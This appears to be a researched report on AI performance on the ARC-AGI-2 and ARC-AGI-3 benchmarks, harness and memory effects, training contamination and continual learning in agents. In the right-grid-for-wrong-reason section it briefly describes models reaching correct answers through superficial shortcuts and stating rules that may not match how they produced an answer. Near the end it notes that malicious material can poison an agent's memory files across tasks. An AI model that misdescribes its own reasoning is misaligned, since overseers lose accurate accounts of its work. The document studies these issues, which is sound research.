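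Getting such a model to run on four small chips took as much ingenuity as the reasoning procedure. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token. All the parts still take up memory, which leaves little for running several attempts at once. Nguyen and Trinh first ran the whole model and scored only 25%, partly because a software fault kept restarting long attempts. They calculated that even without the fault, the model would have left nearly half of the test grids unanswered after twelve hours. They then removed about two fifths of the experts, those that mattered least for code and ARC puzzles, and added a tool for checking programs. Their score then rose to 56.67%. Frieder removed experts too, and stored most of the rest at three bits per weight. *No Silver Bullets* credits the result to the combination of many such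 choices.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new science. The contest is evidence against the second claim if efficiency means computing cost, because a year of what looks mostly like engineering nearly quadrupled the winning score within limits that had cost 20 cents a task. If efficiency means how much experience a system needs, their judgment still stands, at least for entries like Frieder's, because the underlying model was pretrained before anyone showed it a puzzle.

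### Learning from the puzzles alone

Some researchers have tried to do without that pretraining. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, goes furthest. It starts with a network of 76,000 random weights and trains it only on the puzzle it has to solve. Training searches for the shortest description from which the network can reproduce the puzzle's known grids. Describing a regularity takes less information than listing every cell, so the search favors descriptions that contain something like the rule. The network then fills in the missing output. CompressARC scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a home graphics card and a few cents' worth of computing.

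Liao and Gu's network learned from less data than any person ever has. But they built some knowledge of grids into its design, for example by making it treat rotated and recolored versions of a grid alike. In Chollet's terms, they cut the network's experience to almost nothing and made up for it partly with priors.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights and learns from many puzzles. It keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and runs this cycle up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, for roughly $2 a task in ARC Prize's tests. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a more conventional small network that matched the ARC-AGI-1 score. The 67 cents covered the whole public set of 400 tasks, or about a sixth of a cent each. The network scored 7%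 on ARC-AGI-2.

In the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million weights, again trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That beat the previous year's winning system, which had started from a pretrained language model. Training from scratch excludes pretraining on general text but can include practice on many artificial puzzles. The best pretrained systems still score much higher.

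### Practice and contamination

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that commercial models have practiced on puzzles like its hidden ones. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color code unprompted, which is strong evidence that it had seen plenty of ARC material. It is weaker evidence that this exposure raised the model's score, because knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't help anyone find a rule, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the exposure helped. Leaked tasks could also explain high scores on the semi-private set, but not Chen's 91.25%, because the private tasks have never been sent to a commercial model.

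Contest entrants openly train their systems on practice puzzles. NVARC used 3.26 million, counting rotated and recolored versions, and *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that used more than 2.3 million artificial ones. A person doing one puzzle a minute, day and night, would need over four years to do 2.3 million. The Foundation publishes training tasks so that solvers can learn what ARC assumes, and practicing on those is legitimate. But the human testers needed no practice, and by Chollet's measure much of what a system learns from two million puzzles counts as priors.

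More practice doesn't always help, however. Nguyen and Trinh generated 12,000 new rules and almost 96,000 puzzles from them, using a computer to check that the rules behaved differently. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised NVARC's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, but when they added the artificial puzzles to the real ones, it scored 28.61%. NVARC may already have learned all it could from artificial puzzles, or the new ones may have been too unlike those people design.

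A second result supports the latter explanation but doesn't settle the question. One of Nguyen and Trinh's reasoning models solved 37% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test grids, but only 5 of 30 artificial puzzles that they had kept back. A solver with a general ability to infer rules should perhaps have done better on the artificial puzzles. But their grids are about twice as large, nobody has tested whether people can solve them, and the model had trained on correct solutions to about half of the public tasks.

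ARC Prize draws a broader conclusion, that AI reasoning works only where the model has enough knowledge of the domain, whereas human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in this way. The claim about people is doubtful. When Dubey and colleagues disguised the familiar objects in a video game, people took about ten times as long to finish it. People too reason best about things they know, and ARC uses only things they have known since early childhood. Other tests provide better evidence for ARC Prize's view. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, so mastering the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had not given it the wider ability that many people took them to measure.

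### The right grid for the wrong reason

A solver can also produce the correct grid without having found the intended rule. In the ring puzzle, the red shapes might all have an even number of cells. If the small square in the test grid also has an even number and the C has an odd number, a solver that counts cells will get the right answer.

In 2023, Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, and two colleagues built ConceptARC, a test of whether a solver has grasped a concept. It covers 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, and varies each one over several puzzles that people find easy. Someone who has grasped a concept should solve nearly all of its puzzles. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues also asked solvers to state their rules, and judged whether each rule expressed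 the concept behind the puzzle.

When the grids were written as text, the best models, including o3, matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's rules did. When the grids were shown as pictures, the models got far fewer answers right, although a good share of their rules captured the concept and the models failed only in applying them. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability with text and understated it with pictures.

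One reply is that a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. A model can find the grid by one method and then describe another, as people do when they explain how they recognized a face. Programs avoid this problem because a program is the rule that produces the grid. Nguyen and Trinh checked such programs and found that about a quarter of those that fit every example failed on the next grid, which gives some support to Mitchell's concern.

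Another reply is that the models tested were from 2025 or were small. A system that gets over 90% of hidden grids right can't be relying mostly on coincidences that fail at the first new case. But it could still be using rules that work on the one or two test grids in each task and would fail on others. Testers could check this fairly easily, because programs already generate unlimited new grids for the rules in ARC-AGI-1's training tasks. They could run a model's solution on hundreds of these grids and count the failures.

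Even a solver that always finds the intended rule has had help from the puzzle's designer, who chose examples that make the rule discoverable. Nguyen and Trinh's generator, for example, accepted a puzzle only if its example pairs ruled out the nearest competing rules. Nobody chooses examples for a person facing an unfamiliar coffee machine, who has to decide which button to press next to learn something, and a wrong press may make a mess.

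## Learning an unfamiliar environment without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a player can learn by trying things out. It has 135 small games with no instructions or stated goal. A player scores well by winning in few moves. When the test came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but it had memory features that ARC Prize's original setup left out. People disagree about whether such features count as part of the system or as help.

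### The games

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo key, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. People see the grid as a picture, while models get it as text. Players know only which actions are available, how to enter them, that this is a game, and that they should try to win.

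The games have four-character codes instead of names, so that names can't give hints. A new player of cd82 doesn't know that one key turns a container and another applies paint. The player also doesn't know that the goal is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner, which requires turning the container the right way before painting.

*ARC-AGI-3* divides what the player needs into four abilities. Exploration means trying the keys to see what each one does. Modeling means using those observations to form a rule that predicts what happens next, such as that the container's direction determines which side gets painted. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for, here by guessing that the corner pattern should be copied. Planning and execution means choosing moves that will produce the pattern, and changing the plan if the result looks wrong. Unlike DQN, which earned points as it played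 Atari games, a player of ARC-AGI-3 gets no confirmation of progress until a level ends.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction that random play can sometimes solve, as it does once in 355 tries in the game ls20. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, and the designers checked that random play didn't beat them even in a million moves. They also left out letters, digits, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that the games would require only core knowledge. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for its yearly competition.

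### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For a single level, let *h* be the number of moves in the human baseline and *a* the number the player took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Because of the square, a player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, not 50%. Later levels count for more, with level 1 having a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a player completes the first *k* of *n* levels, the score for the game is

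E = min[ (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + k·S_k) / (1 + … + n) ]

The first term is a ceiling, so a player can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The final score is the average of E over all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 moves each, and a player completes three of them in 10, 20 and 40 moves.

| Level | Weight | Moves | Level score | Weight × score |
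|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 4 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the score is 1.6875/15, or 11.25%. Completing the same three levels in 10 moves each would have given the player 6/15, or 40%, the maximum for those levels. Since a player can finish most of the levels and still score about 11%, a low score doesn't mean that a system has learned nothing.

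Only moves in the game count against a model's score, so it can reason for any length of time between moves, or run a program if it has the tools. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. The cutoff hardly affects the score, because a level completed at that limit earns only 4%.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different maximum scores for a level, 115% in the text and 132% in the equation, which squares 1.15. If a player completed the first four levels above in 5 moves each and the last in 20, the score would be 85% by the text and 96.5% by the equation. Either way, very efficient levels can make up for inefficient ones. A player can therefore score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 100% as meaning that the AI matched or beat the baseline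 on every level. For example, a player who took 5 moves on each of the first four levels and 11 on the last would score 100% despite missing the baseline on the last.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It didn't select them for skill at puzzles or tell them that the study involved AI. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, enough for about nine games, and each person got one attempt at a game. Half the attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. A game could enter the test only if at least two people had completed all its levels.

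That is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Individual testers often failed. The foundation published records of 342 attempts at the public games, and the player completed every level in only 145 (42%). All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. The average would probably be lower on the hidden games, which are harder.

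The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so on a hard level it may reflect only a small minority of testers. A model that matches the baseline on every level has therefore done considerably better than a typical tester.

ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky run could otherwise set the baseline. The Decoder reported that under the old rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the models in March with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. In the scores ARC Prize published after the change, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. These scores are so close to zero that the order of the models means very little.

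### Why models scored below 1%

ARC Prize ruled out the possibility that models scored low because they couldn't make sense of a picture written out as text. It used a harness from Duke University that let a model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of one game, tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with the harness, so it must have been able to read the grid. On bp35, however, it scored 0% with or without it.

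In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play by two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. Three errors recurred in the records.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not how to use it. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never worked out how to use the two keys together to copy the pattern.

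Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 confused ls20, which involves combinations of keys, with the brick-breaking game Breakout, and wasted moves on actions that made sense only in Breakout.

A model could win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. This was wrong, but the level could be won despite the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. By then Opus had decided that it could win by clicking on each target, and it got no further.

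ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled too quickly on a false theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but rarely committed to any of them.

### From 0.5% to 100%

Until September, ARC Prize tested all models with the Standard harness, a minimal setup that carries forward a model's written replies, which can include notes to itself. Since then it has also used the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its developer's memory features. The table gives the main results of 2026.

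| Date | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July 29 | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
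| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | semi-private | not stated | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | semi-private | not stated | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December 4 | Tufa Labs | fully private | own, offline | 72.6% |

Some widely reported comparisons mix these conditions. The Decoder described GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% as beating Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's came from the semi-private games, which are harder. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

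The Standard harness also changed during the year. When Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* linked to a reworded prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. So the earliest and later scores come from slightly different conditions, though the new prompt can't explain much of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

The improvement was largely confined to the strongest models. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, from November, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, at 61.3% and 2.8%. A model can be good at inferring rules from examples it is given and still be poor at finding its own evidence.

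Tufa Labs earned its 72.6% in ARC Prize's competition, where systems run offline on games that ARC Prize has never sent to a commercial model. According to ARC Prize, the team's June entry used a small open model and treated each game as a programming problem. It turned the game state into Python variables, ran code to examine them, took an action, and looked at the result. Because Tufa Labs built its system for these games, its score is weaker evidence of general adaptability than a commercial model's score. The score also makes it unlikely that leaked games explain success on the test.

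Frieder describes a similar offline system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours of running time. Its agents try a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. They record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available after the model's context fills up. Unlike DQN, the system doesn't train any weights on the games it is tested on, so whatever it learns about a game is in its context or in those files.

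### Does memory count as help?

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished much longer commercial games, scored only 7.8%. The company traced much of the low score to the Standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 grids, while the sixth level of the game vc33 alone takes about 50 moves.

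OpenAI reran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote one sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

This may account for some of the errors that ARC Prize found in May. A model that has to interpret a game from scratch on every move is likely to keep switching theories about what kind of game it is, as GPT-5.5 did. But Opus 4.7 failed in ka59 because it held on to a false theory, which forgetting doesn't explain.

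OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells access to these settings. But ARC Prize found a larger effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra itself. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
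| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW pointed out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also criticized the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledged making that comparison in its own launch coverage.

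The criticism of the comparison is right, but the headline is overstated. The score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, and the adapter can't have caused that increase. Memory only lets a model use what it has already worked out. Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's rerun and still reached just 38.3% on the easier games.

ARC Prize has good reasons for keeping the Standard harness. The harness gives every model the same conditions and all the information needed to win, and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. The adapter, by contrast, differs from one company to another, and outsiders can't see the reasoning it preserves, so they can't check exactly what a model carried from one move to the next.

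When models are compared with people, however, memory should count as part of the system. The Standard score compares people who remember their reasoning between moves with models that don't. If the human testers had been limited to short written notes, they would probably have needed more moves, which would have changed the baseline. The score is still useful for comparing models with one another and for measuring how well they choose what to record.

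Chollet acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons between companies less fair, but told The Decoder that this was acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." Since September, ARC Prize has reported labeled results for both harnesses.

The memory features, retained reasoning and compaction, contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses the same settings for programming and ordinary conversation. A harness written for these games, by contrast, can contain strategies that people worked out in advance, in which case the score partly measures those people's work. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize built a harness with as much human knowledge of the games as possible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 95.3% on the public games in April, when the best models alone scored below 1% on the semi-private ones.

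General-purpose software can apparently make a large difference too. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness the company offers to developers. This was presumably on the public games, since ARC Prize doesn't give outside developers the hidden ones. The company was reporting on its own product, but if the result is right, Opus 5's official score of 30.2% was far below what the model could do with ordinary tools.

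The line between model and harness will probably keep moving. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that developers would build the best general ideas from external harnesses into their own systems. They had already done this with step-by-step reasoning.

### Astra's notes

In the Standard harness, a model preserves what it has understood mainly through its notes. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for them, somewhat like algebra. In the game s5i5, which has colored mechanisms that grow and shrink, one plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning that the mechanism of color 8 should extend to length 3 and the one of color 10 should retract to length 2. Another note listed the grid coordinates of the controls that made each change. In the game wa30, the note "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

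A note like this replaces a grid of 4,096 cells with the few facts that matter for the next move. A programmer had to give the General Problem Solver its operators and its terms for describing states, but Astra worked out its own by playing, without anyone telling it what the game was about. The player's position and direction describe a state, and "extend" and "retract" are operators.

ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and held more information. The records of play don't prove that the notation caused the higher scores, since a model that understands a game better will also write better notes about it. The games are also much easier to describe this way than a kitchen or an argument between colleagues, because they have a small number of objects at exact positions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

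Astra built tools for each game when ARC Prize let it run code in an outside harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added programs for fighting, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened on the screen. Such checks guard against the kind of error Opus 4.7 made in ka59, where it kept a false theory because nothing had tested it. The human testers had no code or even scratch paper, so results from PRO-LONG aren't comparable with theirs.

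### Fewer moves at a higher price

At maximum reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency, because an AI might need far more exploration than a person even in games it could solve. Programs that search by brute force still do. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to all-or-nothing: once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

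Astra needed less experience of each game than the people in the baseline did, which is a strong result by the usual standard of sample efficiency. Experience is counted in moves because they are the only way to get new information about a game. The count excludes both Astra's pretraining and what the people had learned growing up.

Part of Astra's advantage may come from how the test is scored. Each move lowers a model's score, but thinking doesn't, so a model benefits from thinking for a long time before each move. The human testers earned $5 for each game they finished and had 90 minutes, so trying a key was often quicker for them than working out what it would do. People paid to save moves would probably have used fewer, though nobody has measured how many.

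However, Astra's thinking costs money. Its 99.9% run on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. Its best run with the Standard harness cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for a win. At the success rate on the public games, this comes to about $35 for each completed game, about a tenth of the cost per game of Astra's 99.9% run. The human figure would be higher for the semi-private games, which presumably fewer people can finish.

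ARC Prize also estimated the electricity a human brain uses during one of these games, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Wages are a better comparison with what ARC Prize paid for Astra, because hiring a person costs more than the electricity their brain uses, and Astra's price covers OpenAI's hardware and other costs as well as power.

More reasoning often made the whole run cheaper. With the adapter, Astra cost $17,332 at maximum reasoning effort and $23,457 with none, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move adds another grid to read. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter also cut token use by 49% and made runs about 3.7 times faster, because Astra had less need to work out the same things again.

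### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% score as reaching the top of the test. At the launch, Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". ARC Prize called Astra a noticeable step change and meaningful progress toward generalization, but declined to call it AGI. It said it had made clear from the start that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived.

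The refusal follows from the foundation's definition of AGI, since these games are a tiny sample of human skills. But when the foundation published the human results, it used the games as evidence that AGI had not arrived, writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Models have since closed the gap with people, at least when they can keep their reasoning. This doesn't establish that AGI has arrived, but anyone who wants to show that it hasn't now needs different evidence.

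Some of that evidence might come from less familiar games. When Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, The Decoder reported tests by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness. Opus 5 had improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle built from common game mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on similar games, but couldn't tell what Anthropic had trained the model on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A few puzzles can't settle the matter, and Ning's results don't apply directly to Astra, which came out later.

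The games test only part of what real work requires. Their rules never change, chance plays no part, and every level has a definite end. Completing a level confirms that the player guessed the goal correctly. Many real projects have no such signal, and the people working on them may disagree about whether they have succeeded. A game takes a person less than half an hour, and what a player learns in one is of little use in the next, whereas an employer expects a new worker to be better at the job in the second month than in the first.

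## Learning on the job and retaining it

An AI assistant has been adding tax to one supplier's prices, which already include it. On Monday, a manager points this out, and the assistant gets that supplier's invoices right for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it makes the same mistake because the correction was only in Monday's text and the model's weights never changed.

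Developers have practical reasons for keeping the weights fixed. Millions of people use the same weights, so a lesson learned in one office would affect everyone else's answers and could carry private information into them. Developers also test a model before release, and those tests would be a poor guide to a model that changed every day. A lasting lesson therefore has to go either into text that the harness retrieves later or into new weights.

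### Keeping the lesson in text

The simplest way for a model to retain what it learns on the job is to keep every task in one conversation. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and large windows hold about a million tokens. If each task adds 20,000 tokens, 50 tasks fill the window. A model that rereads everything at the start of each task will by then have processed 25.5 million tokens, although the tasks added only one million. Providers charge less for text they have processed recently, but each task still costs more as the history grows.

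When the context window is full, the harness can replace earlier text with a summary (compaction), but the model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. The summary might mention that the manager was unhappy about an invoice but omit the rule about tax.

Notes and searchable files can outlast any conversation, and they take little compute to use because the model opens only what it needs. *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes Hermes Agent, which writes itself an instruction file after it completes a long job or fixes an error. To keep the collection manageable, a background program archives any file unused for more than 90 days. That seems sensible for most work, but it would archive the instructions for a yearly job, such as preparing a company's annual accounts, before they were needed again.

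An agent's notes can also be wrong. In one of the text games from *Learn2Play Bench*, players combine ingredients to make gems. Li and colleagues found that after a single failed combination, one agent's notes ruled out a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked. A full record of play would at least have shown that the rule rested on one attempt. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that false or malicious material that enters an agent's files during one task can influence many later ones.

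### Putting the lesson into the weights

Developers can instead train the model further on its new experience. The model can then use the lesson without notes, but the training can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a tiny network predicts the price of a café order by adding two weights, one for coffee and one for cake. It trains first on orders of both together, which cost $6, and settles on $3 for each. Then it trains on orders of coffee alone, which cost $4. Training raises the coffee weight to 4 and stops, because every prediction about the new orders is right. But the cake weight is still 3, so the network predicts $7 for coffee and cake instead of $6. Weights of 4 and 2 would have fit all the orders, but the new orders included no cake, so training on them didn't change the cake weight.

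Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, using a network that learned to add one to other digits and lost this ability as it learned to add two. Large models have the same problem. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), training on one task after another improved the models' specialist knowledge but worsened their reasoning and reading comprehension.

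The most common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the café example, it would lead the network to 4 and 2. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this simple method often works well, citing a Japanese model that developers made by further training Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English. But people outside the company that built a model often can't get its original data. *DYNA* (2026) describes another remedy, which penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. In the café example, a strong penalty would hold the coffee weight near 3, so the network would still produce the old total but hardly learn the new price.

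Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that much of the forgetting occurs in a language model's output weights. The model has a separate row of these weights for each token it can write, and the forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A plausible reason is that each training step lowers the probability of every token except the one that came next, so training only ever lowers the probability of tokens that never appear. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. In one setting, combining the change with replay removed about 80%. Correcting the rows after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to be in place during training.

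Updating a model's weights during use would come closest to how people seem to learn. The ARChitects' system already adjusts its weights for each ARC puzzle, but a system doing a job would have to keep the changes and build on them. Each customer would then need a separate set of weights, or at least a small add-on, and each set could pick up its own errors. Training on a single correction may also teach the model less than reading it in the prompt would. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "X composed Y" and found that the models usually couldn't answer "Who composed Y?", though they could when the fact was in the prompt.

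Commercial models do get new weights when the developer trains the next version, using plenty of old data to protect earlier skills. The manager's tax rule may reach that version months later, but only if the developer trains on such conversations, which many business contracts forbid. Unlike training a human workforce, retraining a model can pass on lessons from millions of conversations to every copy at once.

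### Do agents improve with practice?

An agent may do well on a series of related tasks because it was good from the start, so the most useful experiments compare an agent that remembers earlier tasks with the same agent starting fresh each time. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names and whose prices are in cents for electronics but sometimes in dollars elsewhere. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

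Asawa and colleagues measured the benefit of memory as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the remaining points that an agent picks up by using memory, so an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had an average gain of 25.4%. When the models kept notes instead, Sonnet's gain fell to 18.2% and GPT-5.4's fell from 20.1% to 7.8%. Agents clearly got better at forecasting sales but hardly improved at interpreting epidemiological studies, where they seem to have fallen for misleading correlations. They were also slow to give up early beliefs when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

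Qin and colleagues gave five agents a series of related machine learning research problems, with 30 minutes for each. Agents that kept their earlier work led agents that started fresh by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. They had mostly reached a first working solution sooner, and then improved it no faster than the others. A person who had kept some old code would show the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that the agents had become better researchers. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had substantially better final results with memory. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best without memory, ended slightly worse with it, perhaps because they had less left to learn.

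Memory also helped modestly in *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), where keeping experience across tasks raised scores in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, by about 16% overall.

For comparison, Li and colleagues had 21 to 30 students play each of their games. The gain in this table is a player's points in later rounds minus their points in earlier ones.

| Player | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
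| Claude Opus 5.5 in a coding harness | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Best person in each game | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 with a full record of earlier rounds | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no record | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average person | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Opus 5 improved only when it had a record of earlier rounds, so its gain came from experience. With the record, it improved about as much as the average student, and Opus 5.5 improved about twice as much. Opus 5 outscored the average student even without the record, so some of the models' lead doesn't come from learning. The harness matters too, because it let Opus 5.5 run calculations, while the students played without code.

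Half of these games change their characters, objects or layout every round but keep the same rules, which helps separate learning a skill from remembering an answer. In one, the player serves dishes to a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes, so noticing that the king dislikes sour food is more useful than remembering that the first dish was a success. Li and colleagues compared the changing games with versions that stayed the same. Opus 5 improved nearly as fast in the changing games (3.5 points a round) as in the fixed ones (4.1), but Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points a round in the fixed games to 2.2 in the changing ones. Much of what Sonnet 5 had seemed to learn was apparently tied to the particular layout.

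Longer and more complicated games have given worse results. The research group Epoch AI had models play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure wilderness board game, 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook and a card database, took notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve. They scored far below the human baseline of 20 out of 21 objectives, which came from one experienced player's memory of a recent game. The choice of cards at the start can double the highest possible score, but each model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games, and in some cases in all of them.

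In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Finding that card was a success, but a player could do it by studying the card database before the first game. The scores would show learning only if they rose from one game to the next.

Starting skill also complicates an earlier comparison with people. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), eight students each played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all of them finished with a higher total than the best model at the time, but that total reflects how well each player began as well as how much they improved.

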